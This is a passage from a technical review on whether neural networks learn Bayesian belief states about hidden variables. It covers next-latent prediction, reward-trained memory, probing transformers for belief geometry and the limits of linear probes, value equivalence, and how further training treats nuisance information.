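The extra loss measures the distance between the predicted and the actual next latent state. At each step, training adjusts only the prediction to reduce this distance, because adjusting the actual state as well could make it constant and therefore easy to predict. A further loss penalizes differences between the token probabilities computed from the predicted state and those computed from the actual one.

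The theorem doesn't require the summary to be compact, since a complete list of the tokens so far would satisfy both conditions. Any compression has to come from the limited size of the networks, so it needs testing. Teoh and colleagues trained transformers on routes that taxis could take through Manhattan, where the hidden state is the current intersection. All the models nearly always chose legal turns on familiar kinds of routes, but other measures separated them:

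| Training objective | Valid new routes | Valid routes with random detours | Same continuation after two routes to one place | Effective dimensions of the latent state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 85% | 65% | 160 |
| Several future tokens | 98.1% | 95% | 64% | 58 |
| Next token and next latent state | 98.7% | 95% | 71% | 53 |

The next-latent model treated different routes to the same intersection alike more often than the other models. It still continued such routes differently in 29% of cases, which a model that tracked only the intersection and the destination would never do. Simply predicting several tokens ahead also gave most of the same advantage in handling detours and in compactness.

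A puzzle about shuffling five objects gave clearer evidence that the method can teach an update rule. Two-layer transformers learned to track the order through 12 moves but failed on longer sequences. The small network that had learned to predict the next latent state was still more than 95% accurate after 36 moves when it ran by itself from the first latent state. Like a filter, it computed each new state from only the previous state and the new input.

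Next-latent prediction had less consistent benefits on other tasks. It raised accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle from 33% to 55%, compared with 42% for the Belief State Transformer, though this gain probably reflects planning more than memory. In language models with 1.3 billion parameters, it raised average accuracy on standard tests only from 58.8% to 59.2% and made next-token prediction slightly worse.

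### What can reward teach by itself?

An agent can also learn its memory without predicting observations. MuZero, which plays board and video games, learns a latent state only from targets for rewards, values and actions. Kim cites it as evidence that a model can support good decisions while discarding most of what the agent observes. In the tiger problem, the reward for opening a door depends on the growl count, so a network has to keep the count to predict that reward, but it doesn't need to remember the tiger's color. In ForkWorld, recurrent agents also learned from reward to remember whether their controls were swapped.

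Rare rewards provide little signal for training memory. Suppose an agent sees a four-digit code on a sign and must type it later to earn a reward. Until the agent types the right code, it gets no reward for remembering it, and a random guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. An agent that also learns to predict observations can learn to remember the code much earlier if it passes the sign twice in an episode, because remembering the code improves its prediction of what the sign will show.

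Moreno and colleagues trained agents in a small version of Pac-Man, where each agent saw only a 5 by 5 window of a 15 by 19 maze. An agent that also learned to reconstruct its observations earned somewhat more reward than one that learned from reward alone, and its memory contained more information about the rest of the maze. The researchers caution that predicting observations may still be too weak a signal to produce a good belief.

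Kim warns that a latent state that depends on one task's rewards can also lose information that a new task needs. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* avoids this during its first phase of training by using rewards to train a separate predictor but not the world model. The latent state then has to serve whatever task comes later, so it may store details that no task will need.

In *From Tokens to Latent States*, Li, Sun and colleagues tested agents in random mazes and found that one with a recurrent memory trained only by reward did worse within the training budget than one with no memory. A third agent did best. It passed its observations and actions through a frozen language model trained only on text, so it had to learn from reward how to use the resulting summary, but not how to build one. Li and colleagues liken this summary to a belief, but the language model was not trained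 to infer the hidden layout of a maze. The agent's success shows that the summary was useful, but not whether it contained anything like a belief.

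## Do trained networks in fact encode beliefs?

A summary can be useful without containing a belief. To check whether a latent state z_t contains one, researchers must compare it with the true belief b_t, so most use small environments whose rules they wrote themselves. They compute b_t for many histories, run a trained network on the same histories, and look for a relation between z_t and b_t.

A network that only stored its complete history would hold enough information to calculate the belief, so finding that information in a network is only weak evidence that it encodes the belief. The evidence is stronger if a simple probe can read the belief from the network's memory, and stronger still if the memory contains little else. The most direct test is to change the belief inside the network and check whether its outputs change as Bayes' rule predicts.

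### Agents trained on reward

Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks to estimate the long-run value of each action after each history, using only rewards as the training signal. Their simplest environment, the T-Maze, is a corridor that ends in a crossroads. The first observation shows whether a treasure lies up or down from the crossroads, and the agent has to remember this until it gets there. The treasure gives a reward of 4, and the discount factor γ is 0.98.

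They measured the mutual information between the latent state z_t and the belief b_t, which is the number of bits that knowing one provides about the other. With a corridor of length 50, a good agent spends equal time in each of 102 combinations of position and treasure side, and its history always reveals which one it is in. The belief therefore carries log₂ 102 ≈ 6.7 bits, and the best networks' latent states contained about 6.5 of those bits. With a corridor of length 100, the limit was 7.7 bits and the best networks reached about 7.0.

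Information and reward rose together during training, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. The agent only has to remember one bit to act well, the side of the treasure, but these networks had to learn values, which also depend on how far along the corridor the agent is. A treasure 50 steps away is worth 4 × 0.98^50 ≈ 1.5, and one 10 steps away is worth about 3.3. The 5 bits are therefore better evidence about what estimating values requires than about what acting requires.

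In the Mountain Hike environment, the agent remains uncertain about the state, whereas in the T-Maze it can always work it out. The agent crosses a mountainous map and observes only a noisy reading of its altitude. In a harder version, it also doesn't know which way it is facing. Lambrechts and colleagues approximated the belief with particles. In the harder version, reward rose steeply as the information the network's memory carried about the belief increased from 2.5 to 4.5 bits, with a correlation of 0.60.

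They then added variables that drifted at random and never affected the reward, and gave the agent noisy observations of them. During training, the networks' information about the useful variables rose and their information about the useless ones fell, but not to zero. With four useless variables in the T-Maze, the latent state still contained more bits about them than about the maze, because they varied so much.

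Other work on recurrent agents supports the same conclusion. In 2023, Hennig and colleagues decoded beliefs from networks trained by reinforcement learning, and *Echo of Bayes* reports reconstructed beliefs that closely match the true ones in two more environments.

### What else the memory contains

A probe can sometimes recover beliefs that a network has not learned to encode. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, found that a flexible probe could recover beliefs fairly accurately from an untrained recurrent layer. Even with random weights, a recurrent network's activations depend on its past inputs, so a powerful enough probe can compute the beliefs from those activations itself.

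They therefore used a stricter test, which Mikulik and colleagues had applied to trained agents in 2020. It requires one function that converts the network's state into the belief and another that converts the belief back. In the tiger problem, two growls from the left lead to the same belief as the sequence left, right, left, left. If a network stores the order of the growls, it has different states after these two histories, and no function of the belief can return both. The test also compares the rewards an agent earns from its original states and from the converted ones.

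Mikulik and colleagues found that agents playing slot machines behaved almost optimally, but their network states could not be reconstructed from the corresponding beliefs, because their memories contained more than the belief. Kuo and colleagues repeated this analysis and compared two recurrent agents of the same size. One learned from reward alone. The other had to predict its next observation and reward, and only this prediction trained its memory. The tasks included slot machines with changing odds, the tiger problem, and a version of it in which the tiger moves.

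On the easier tasks, both agents earned close to the best possible reward, but the predictive agent's states matched the beliefs more closely. The match was in a narrow layer between its recurrent memory and its policy. Both agents' recurrent memories still contained surplus detail, so training on prediction produced something close to a belief without removing everything else.

The better match went along with better behaviour on the hardest tasks. One task had eleven slot machines. One machine paid 5, nine paid 1, and the eleventh paid very little, but the size of its payout revealed which machine paid 5. The agent trained on reward learned to try the eleventh machine but did not use the information consistently. The predictive agent learned the best policy. Kuo and colleagues also trained both agents on a task with a moving tiger whose growls were 70% accurate, then tested them with growls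 that were 80% accurate. The predictive agent's average total reward was −15.9, and the reward-trained agent's was −25.6.

### A fractal made of beliefs

Networks that only predict sequences allow a more striking test, because a researcher can choose a process for which beliefs about the hidden state form a distinctive pattern. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used a process named Mess3. It has three hidden states, A, B and C, and no actions affect it. At each step it emits one of three symbols with the same labels. In the version used to train their network, the state stays the same with probability 0.90 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The resulting state then emits its own symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.075.

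An ideal observer updates its belief with the usual two steps:

| Symbols so far | Belief in state A | Belief in state B | Belief in state C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

Unlike the order of the growls, the order of the symbols matters, because the state may have changed between one symbol and the next.

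Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. Seeing an A moves every point of the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of the triangle, pulled towards the A corner. B and C do the same for their corners, so there are three copies after one symbol, nine after two and 27 after three. The beliefs an observer can reach therefore form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

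Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol. At each position, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. They fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in their model's residual stream to the three probabilities of the ideal belief, then plotted the result for every input. They coloured each point by mixing red, green and blue in proportion to the true probabilities. The plot reproduces the fractal, with the colours in the right places.

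A linear map with 64 inputs might be flexible enough to produce almost any pattern, so the experiment included controls. The pattern appeared gradually during training. A map fitted on 20% of the network's inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the beliefs were shuffled among the network's inputs, the map placed every point near the centre of the triangle.

There is still a reason to be cautious about Mess3. The probability that the next symbol is A is

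1/3 + 0.66 × (b(A) − 1/3),

where b(A) is the belief in state A. Anyone who knows the next-symbol probabilities can solve this for the belief. Any network that predicts Mess3 well must therefore make the belief available at its output, whatever it does internally.

Their other process avoids this problem. It repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer that knows it has just seen the first bit of a group gives the second bit even odds whatever the first was, but needs to remember the first to predict the third. An ideal observer of this process has 36 different beliefs, many of which predict the next bit identically. The transformer represented these beliefs differently. Distances between its representations matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.95, compared with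 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions.

These beliefs could be read only from all the layers together, not from any single layer. The last layer needs only the information that determines the next bit, and a later position can retrieve the rest from earlier layers. The task also doesn't require the network to encode the beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that predicts this process perfectly without doing so.

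### How a transformer gets there

The belief filter processes a history one step at a time, while a transformer's attention processes all earlier positions at once. Shai and colleagues did not test how the network computed its beliefs. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues analyzed the internals of a one-layer transformer trained on versions of Mess3 to find out (*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, 2025).

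In one version, each state emits its own symbol with probability 0.6 and moves to each of the other two states with probability 0.15. The attention step behaves as if it starts with a probability of one third for each state and adds a separate correction for every past symbol. One A symbol raises the probability of state A from 0.333 to 0.600, a correction of 0.267. Each later step multiplies that correction by 0.55, because the state may have changed since.

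| Symbols so far | Sum of separate corrections, state A | Exact belief in state A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A, A | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| A, A, A | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| A, A, A, A | 0.87 | 0.81 |

Attention adds corrections, whereas Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, so the sum overstates repeated evidence. After the attention step, the activations form a different fractal from that of the beliefs. The belief fractal appears only after the next part of the layer, a small feedforward network, transforms the sum. Piotrowski and colleagues could predict the attention weights and the intermediate pattern in detail from this account, which is much stronger evidence about the mechanism than a successful probe would be.

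### Beliefs in ordinary text

Nobody can write down the hidden states of English, so it is hard to say what a language model should believe about them. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) avoids this problem by adding a hidden state of known design. Jerpelea had a language model write ordinary text while shifting its activations in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. About every 20 tokens, the direction changed to one of its two neighbours on the ring. Jerpelea then trained a second, smaller transformer, with 110 million parameters, only to predict this text.

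An ideal observer who knew how each nudge altered the writer's word choices would have identified the active direction 76% of the time. A linear probe on the smaller transformer identified it 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and the probe's estimates matched the ideal observer's belief with an R² of 0.49. The transformer had therefore learned to track a hidden variable it was never given, even though each word carried very weak evidence about it.

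Another transformer, trained on text where the direction could jump anywhere on the ring, did nearly as well on the same documents, with an R² of 0.41. It had seen the eight directions but could not have learned which ones were neighbours. Most of the probe's R² must therefore come from the transformer recognising the current direction, and only the difference of 0.08 is evidence that the first transformer had also learned how the hidden state moves. As expected, the difference disappears before the first change in each document.

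Pretrained language models can also infer hidden facts from a prompt. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2 long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions roughly matched the curve, and its activations varied smoothly with the curve's mean and spread. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700, the model responded as an observer reasonably might when reconsidering what it is looking at. Its predicted mean followed quickly, while its predicted spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover.

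The activations for different means lay along a curve. Sarfati and colleagues tried to change the model's estimate of the mean from 300 to 500 by moving its activations halfway along the straight line towards those for 700. The predicted mean moved to 500, but the predictions also became much more spread out. Moving the activations along the curve instead avoided most of this extra spread. A linear edit can therefore change more of a belief than the experimenter intended, even when linear probes decode that belief well.

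Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*. They gave language models sequences from hidden Markov models, which, like Mess3, have hidden states and no actions. The language models had not been trained on these processes, so they had to infer both the rules and the current state from the prompt. Across 12 language models and 75 processes, their predictions generally approached those of an ideal observer who knew the rules. In Qwen-3-1.7B, a probe could recover the ideal observer's belief almost perfectly from nearly every layer.

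The same researchers then took activations from one sequence and inserted them while the model was processing another. In the later layers, this moved the prediction towards the one the inserted belief implied. In the first few layers, it sometimes had no effect, although the belief was already readable there. One likely reason is that later layers could still attend to the original symbols. The belief was also readable in another model, OLMo-2-1B, which predicted these sequences less well, but inserting it had no effect at any layer.

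Dai and colleagues also tested which approximate method the models' activations resembled most. The closest match was a predictor that uses only a fixed number of recent symbols, with weights it adjusts as it sees more of the sequence. They conclude that the models do not perform optimal step-by-step inference, even where a longer memory would improve their predictions. A short window approximates the belief well on many of these processes, because old evidence goes out of date. In the version of Mess3 that Piotrowski and colleagues studied, a symbol's correction to the belief shrinks to 3% of its original size after six steps. A window that short would be useless to an agent that had to remember a code while moving down a long corridor.

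### When a probe reads what the network ignores

The failures in OLMo-2-1B and in Qwen's early layers could mean that a belief can be present and readable without affecting the output, or that the probe was reading the wrong thing. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) showed that a probe can read the wrong thing even in the transformer that Shai and colleagues trained on Mess3.

A linear probe gives a weight to each direction in which a network's activations vary. If the directions are uncorrelated, the ordinary least-squares method sets each weight to

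weight = covariance with the belief / variance of the activations.

A direction in which the activations barely vary can therefore receive a large weight. Suppose one direction has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with the belief, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Dividing covariance by variance gives weights of 0.25 and 10. The probe's weight vector then points mostly along the second direction, even though the network may not use it.

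Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights, which adds a constant to the variance in the formula. With a constant of 0.1, the weights become 0.24 and 0.01. Emneby and colleagues compared the two methods with a third, which searches directly for the activations that change the output correctly. For each, they shifted the belief that the method found and compared the network's new predictions with those that the shifted belief implies:

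| Method, applied to Mess3 | Error in reading the belief | Error in predictions after shifting it |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, no penalty | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Direct search for effective changes | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The probe without a penalty read the belief about 40 times more accurately than ridge regression, but shifting the belief along its directions had almost no effect. Over 90% of the probe's squared weight was on one direction in which the activations hardly varied. The probe also read the belief better than ridge regression on fresh data, so testing it that way would not have exposed the problem. The same method failed in Llama-2-7B when the researchers tried to change the decade in which the model placed a person's birth. Ridge regression and the direct search each roughly halved the error.

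Shai and colleagues used regression without a penalty, so their crisp fractal is not a reliable picture of what the network uses. Ridge regression produces a visibly distorted triangle, but steering with it mostly changes the predictions as Bayes' rule requires. On balance, this strengthens the case that the network uses a belief, though a rougher one than first appeared.

Emneby and colleagues made their changes at the very end of the network, where the only remaining step is to turn activations into next-symbol probabilities. For Mess3 those probabilities determine the belief, so successful steering at that point provides little evidence about how the network updates its belief or carries it forward.

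*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) comes closer to testing the update itself. Its sequences consist of groups of three symbols in random order, one for a cause and two for its effects. Each symbol can be positive or negative. If each effect matches its cause with probability 0.8, one positive effect makes a positive cause 80% likely. Two positive effects make it 94% likely, and one positive and one negative effect leave it at 50%, as with opposing growls.

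Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 tiny transformers on three sets of symbols with different matching probabilities. For one set, the training never taught the networks to predict a cause after both effects. The networks could do it anyway, less accurately than for the other sets but far better than a random baseline. A lookup table of training cases could not have done this, so the networks seem to have learned a general way of adding up evidence and applied it to new symbols. When Mohammadpour and Franke edited the internal quantity that tracked the evidence, the predictions shifted as Bayes' rule requires.

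The effect of an edit also depends on the layer where it is made. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, trained networks to predict the moves of agents heading for a series of coloured locations. The networks never received the agents' current destinations, but a probe could read a probability for each possible destination, and these probabilities concentrated on the correct one as evidence accumulated. The probe worked well from the middle layers to the last, but steering worked best in the middle, probably because the later layers had already begun to turn the destination into individual moves. If an edit fails at one layer, the network may still use the belief at another.

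*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) sets a high standard for claims that a transformer tracks a set of states. The proposed states must predict how the network's state changes on new data, and editing one of them must have the specific effect expected from the underlying process.

### From belief to action

Even a belief that affects an agent's outputs may not guide its actions well. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied this in gpt-oss-20b, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. The model had to cross a grid, collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. The prompt showed the whole grid, so nothing was hidden. The "belief" here is a probe's estimate of the current state from the model's activations, and the probe's uncertainty may not match the model's.

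The researchers inferred the model's values from its behaviour, then measured how much value its action lost compared with the best action under that estimated belief. After the model had reasoned, the average loss fell from 0.47 to 0.27. By this measure, its actions became more consistent with the estimated belief, even though the probe's estimate of the state had become less certain. However, on held-out states, the inferred values predicted only 29% of the model's choices among four actions before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. The inferred values are too unreliable for the sizes of these losses to mean much.

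The experiments that changed the model's reasoning are more informative. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence stating that the model's second choice was the correct action. When the model gave its eventual action a probability below 0.7, the sentence changed its choice every time, and at 0.95 or above it did so in 62.5% of cases. Steering the activations towards a particular action worked in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random change of equal size. Replacing the model's entire internal state at the last 12 reasoning tokens worked in 21% of cases.

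The written reasoning comes before the model's action on the current observation and influences it, so it is a form of memory in the sense used here. An experimenter who looks only at the activations around the final decision could miss it. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into the wall, so having the right information was not enough to make it act correctly. The theorem that an agent can act optimally from its belief does not guarantee that a trained agent will do so.

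### Good predictions from a bad map

A different objection is that some networks predict well even though they represent the world incoherently. Vafa and colleagues made this case in 2024 with transformers trained on taxi routes. Teoh and colleagues found the same pattern in their Manhattan experiments. Their next-token model nearly always produced valid new routes, but when two routes led to the same intersection, it often continued them differently.

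Ordinary prediction error hardly penalises such faults. Many wrong beliefs lead to the same legal turn as the correct belief, and the cases in which they don't may be rare in the training data. Shai and colleagues' theory concerns networks that predict as well as possible, and they acknowledge that real language models don't predict that well. A network can come close to the minimum loss while its beliefs are seriously wrong in unusual situations, such as a detour.

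In 2025 Vafa and colleagues found a related problem in a transformer trained on planetary orbits. It predicted the orbits accurately, but when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravitation. This is weaker evidence against the claim that networks encode beliefs, because a network can forecast an orbit from its shape without representing any force. But it shows that a summary good enough for one kind of prediction may be a poor basis for another.

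The taxi results are not inevitable either. Teoh and colleagues' model became somewhat more consistent when it also learned to predict its own next latent state. Mohammadpour and Franke's networks correctly combined evidence for symbols they had never seen in that arrangement, which their training did not require. But those networks only had to add two pieces of evidence, while a map of Manhattan has thousands of intersections.

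### From three states to a world

The processes that Shai and colleagues studied had three to five hidden states. A house with 20 hidden facts, each true or false, has about a million possible states, and an exact belief would need a probability for each. The latent state of a typical world model has at most several thousand numbers, so it cannot store an arbitrary belief over that many states in the direct form that probes found for Mess3.

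The network could store much less if the facts are independent of one another, because 20 separate probabilities would then be enough. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) provides some support for this. When several independent hidden processes jointly produced the data, transformers learned a separate belief about each process and kept these beliefs in nearly perpendicular directions. Separate probabilities are not enough when the facts depend on one another, as the robot's room and floor do in the earlier example.

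For ordinary language, it isn't even clear which hidden states to look for. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that searches large language models for activations arranged like the triangle of Mess3, or its equivalent with more corners. According to the paper, such shapes can arise for other reasons, and it is an open question whether language models hold beliefs of this kind about things like the topic or what a pronoun refers to.

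World models also differ from most of these networks in that they must predict the results of actions. Mess3, Jerpelea's text and Dai and colleagues' sequences contain no actions. The experiments by Lambrechts and by Kuo include actions, and the T-Maze also requires an agent to remember a fact for 100 steps, but their environments are tiny. The case for beliefs in a large video model is therefore extrapolated from small agents and from networks that predict sequences without actions.

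Jerpelea's approach suggests a way to test such a model without knowing all of its hidden states. An experimenter could simulate a room in which a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out on the left or the right, with known probabilities that depend on what happened earlier. The experimenter could then train a ridge probe to read the probability of "left" from the model's activations while the ball is out of view. If changing the activations to raise that probability made the ball appear on the left correspondingly more often in the model's predicted videos, the model would be using a belief about something not visible in its input.

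## Which parts of a belief can memory leave out?

An exact belief is enough to find the best action for any reward that depends on the hidden state. An agent with only one task usually needs less information. How much less depends on whether it must use its memory to predict observations, predict rewards or only choose actions.

### The tiger and the radio

Suppose the tiger problem also includes a radio in the next room, tuned to either a talk station or a music station. Each time the agent listens, it hears a growl as before and a moment of speech or music, which matches the station 90% of the time. The tiger's side is a task variable. The station has no connection with the tiger or the reward, so it is a nuisance variable. The two variables give four hidden states.

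| What the agent has heard | Chance that the next growl comes from the left | Chance that the next radio sound is speech | Expected reward from opening the right-hand door | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One left growl, with speech | 0.75 | 0.82 | −6.5 | Listen |
| One left growl, with music | 0.75 | 0.18 | −6.5 | Listen |
| A left growl with speech, then a right growl with music | 0.50 | 0.50 | −45 | Listen |
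| Two left growls, both with speech | 0.83 | 0.89 | +6.7 | Open the right-hand door |

The agent has to distinguish all four histories to predict everything it will hear, but it can predict rewards from the growl count alone, without remembering the radio. It needs only one of three labels (listen, open left or open right) to choose its next action.

Good control can therefore require much less than good prediction. But a memory that predicts observations perfectly can also lack information that control needs. Suppose there is no radio, the tiger falls asleep after two growls, and the agent never sees what is behind the door it opens or what reward it receives. The tiger's location then has no effect on the agent's future observations, so a latent state can predict those observations perfectly without retaining either growl. However, an agent that remembers two growls from the left can open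 the right-hand door for an expected reward of 6.7, while one that has forgotten them should leave both doors shut, for a reward of −1.

Kim states that two histories can lead to the same predictions of future observations and still differ in Q*(h, a), the highest return an agent can expect after history h if it takes action a. A loss that also penalises poor reward predictions, as PlaNet's does, trains memory to keep this difference, but only for the rewards it covers.

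### What a model for planning needs

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, compare information states with a weaker kind of summary that determines only Q*(h, a) for every action. They prove that every information state is also a summary of this kind, but not the reverse.

They also prove that a summary that determines Q* and predicts its own next value must predict the reward. If z is the present summary and z′ the next one, the expected reward is

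Q*(z, a) − γ E[max_a′ Q*(z′, a′)],

because Q* is the reward plus the discounted value of what follows. An agent that learns both things therefore doesn't need a separate loss for rewards.

According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the latent state of the game-playing agent MuZero does not have to contain enough information to reconstruct an observation, or correspond to the true state of the environment. Ni and colleagues leave open which kind of summary MuZero learns, because its training does not require a latent state to predict the next one.

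Value equivalence explains why such a model can still be good for planning. A planner repeatedly replaces its estimate of a state's value with the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) defines two models as value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value estimates, if these updates give the same results in both. The theory assumes visible states, but it applies equally to deciding which features of a world are worth modelling.

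A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), requires only that each policy have the same expected total reward in the model as in the real environment. A model can meet this requirement even if it is completely wrong about features that never affect reward, such as by having the radio change station at every step. If the requirement holds for all policies, the best policy in the model is also the best in the environment. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training reduces an upper bound on the model's error in expected total reward.

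### Summaries that cannot update themselves

The three labels in the tiger problem are enough to choose an action, but not to determine the next label. Suppose the agent remembers only "listen" and then hears a growl from the left. If it had already heard one more growl from the left than from the right, it should now open the right-hand door. If it had heard equally many from each side, it should listen again. To follow the best policy while updating its own memory, the agent must distinguish five values of the difference between left and right growls, from −2 to 2, although there are only three actions.

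*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls a latent state control sufficient if an agent that acts on it can do as well as one that uses the full history. The three labels pass this test if the model computes a new label from the full history at every step. A transformer that can attend to the full history could do this, but a recurrent network could not.

A nuisance variable can cause the same problem, as in this example adapted from *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Suppose the tiger is silent, but the agent can look at two lamps, one above each door. The lamp on the tiger's side lights up if the wires are straight, and the other lamp lights up if they are crossed. The agent glimpses the wires once, before it looks at the lamps.

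At that moment, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.5 whether the wires are straight or crossed. Each action also has the same Q* in both cases, because the agent can find the tiger either way as long as it knows the wiring. A summary can therefore determine Q* exactly without recording which wiring the agent saw. But when the left lamp lights up, the tiger is on the left if the wires are straight and on the right if they are crossed, so an agent that has forgotten the wiring learns nothing from the lamp about where the tiger is.

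Separate probabilities for the two variables are not enough here either, just as they were not for the robot's room and floor. Suppose the agent sees the left lamp light up before it sees the wires:

| What the agent has seen | Full belief | Tiger on the left, full belief | Tiger on the left, separate probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 for each of the four states | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left lamp | 0.5 for left and straight, 0.5 for right and crossed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
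| Left lamp, then straight wires | 1 for left and straight | 1 | 0.5 |

The lamp tells the agent only how the two variables are linked, so the separate probabilities stay at 0.5.

In *Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space*, Schwarcz (2026) measured this loss in a task where each observation depends on how several hidden variables interact. An observer with separate probabilities for each variable did increasingly worse than one with the full belief as time passed and as more variables interacted, and it sometimes assigned high probability to a wrong answer. Fully trained recurrent networks matched the observer with the full belief. Networks with fixed random connections and a trained output layer did only as well as the observer with separate probabilities. Schwarcz trained both kinds of network on the answers of the observer with the full belief, so the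 comparison shows what each can represent rather than what it would learn from reward.

Poupart and Boutilier, in *Value-directed Compression of POMDPs*, give a procedure for finding the smallest summary, made of weighted sums of the belief's probabilities, that predicts rewards and can be updated without the full belief. The procedure starts with the sums that give the expected rewards. For each action and observation, it computes the sums needed now to calculate the existing ones at the next step. It adds any that the existing sums do not already determine, and repeats until there is nothing to add.

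In a test problem with 32 hidden states, seven numbers were enough. In the lamp problem, the expected rewards depend only on the probability that the tiger is on the left, but the procedure would still keep the probabilities of all four states. Poupart and Boutilier argue that a POMDP with randomly chosen probabilities and rewards could almost never be compressed without loss, so such compression depends on special structure in the problem.

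### What training does with information it no longer needs

Li and colleagues studied what networks do with the part of a belief that a task doesn't require. They trained small transformers and recurrent networks to predict sequences almost perfectly, then trained them further on a task that depended on only part of the hidden state. Developers train language models in a similar order, first on text and then on chosen tasks.

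In their main world, the task variable and the nuisance variable each have three values and change independently. The network reads a sequence of tokens that gives noisy evidence about both. When it reaches a query marker, it chooses one of six tokens and gets a reward if that token's class matches the task variable. Each class has two tokens, so two answers are always equally good. Before the further training, a network's preference between them depends on its belief about the nuisance variable.

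Part of a belief about hidden state affects predictions of the next token, while the rest affects only later ones. In one example, a nuisance variable has three values, and one of them produces either of two tokens with equal probability. Being certain of that value gives the same prediction for the next token as even odds on the other two values, but different predictions for the tokens after that.

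The researchers compared each network with its earlier self on three measures:

- Whether the network still represents the nuisance belief, judged by how well a linear probe can read it.
- Whether the network still uses it, judged by how much its choice changes between two histories with the same evidence about the task variable but different evidence about the nuisance variable.
- How much of the variance in the network's activations the nuisance belief accounts for.

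These measures can change independently. If a network stores a quantity at a tenth of its original size and later weights multiply it by ten, the stored quantity's variance falls by a factor of 100, but the network behaves exactly as before. Li and colleagues call information "erased" if a probe can no longer read it, "rerouted" if a probe can still read it but the choice no longer depends on it, and "rescaled" if only its variance has fallen.

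They used probes without a penalty on large weights because a penalty can make a small signal look like a missing one. When they shrank the nuisance part of an exact belief to 3% of its size, the share of variation that a probe could explain fell from 0.95 to 0.14 with a penalty and did not change without one. Emneby and colleagues showed that probes without a penalty can read directions that a network doesn't use, but the measure of use doesn't rely on a probe.

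In the table, a value of 1 means no change from the network before further training, and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from that earlier network.

| Further training of the transformer | Readable: part that affects the next token | Readable: part that affects only later tokens | Effect on the choice | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, β = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
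| Reward or ranked answers, weaker penalty (about β = 0.04) | 0.98–1.00 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.13–0.18 |
| Reward, no penalty | 0.97 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.07–0.10 |
| Copying correct answers | 0.96–0.98 | 0.59–0.75 | 0.15–0.22 | 0.03–0.13 |
| Copying, with strong weight decay | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| Reward, β = 0.04, with strong weight decay | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.32 |

Most of the nuisance belief remained readable unless the researchers added strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. Even then, erasure took much longer than an ordinary run of 5,000 steps. In the networks that copied answers, the part relevant only to later tokens was still at 0.69 after 10,000 steps and 0.30 after 30,000, and fell to 0.001 only after 50,000.

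The penalty largely determined whether the network kept using the belief. It is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new policy and the starting one, π₀. If q(h, a) is the expected reward for action a after history h, the best policy under the penalty is

π(a | h) ∝ π₀(a | h) exp(q(h, a)/β).

Suppose the starting network gives the two tokens of one class probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, and all other tokens together 0.60. Each token of that class has an expected reward of 0.8, and every other token has 0.1. With β = 0.3, the new probabilities are 0.65, 0.22 and 0.13. The likelier class now has most of the probability, but one of its tokens is still three times as probable as the other. That ratio came from the nuisance belief, so the policy must continue to use the belief for any β above zero.

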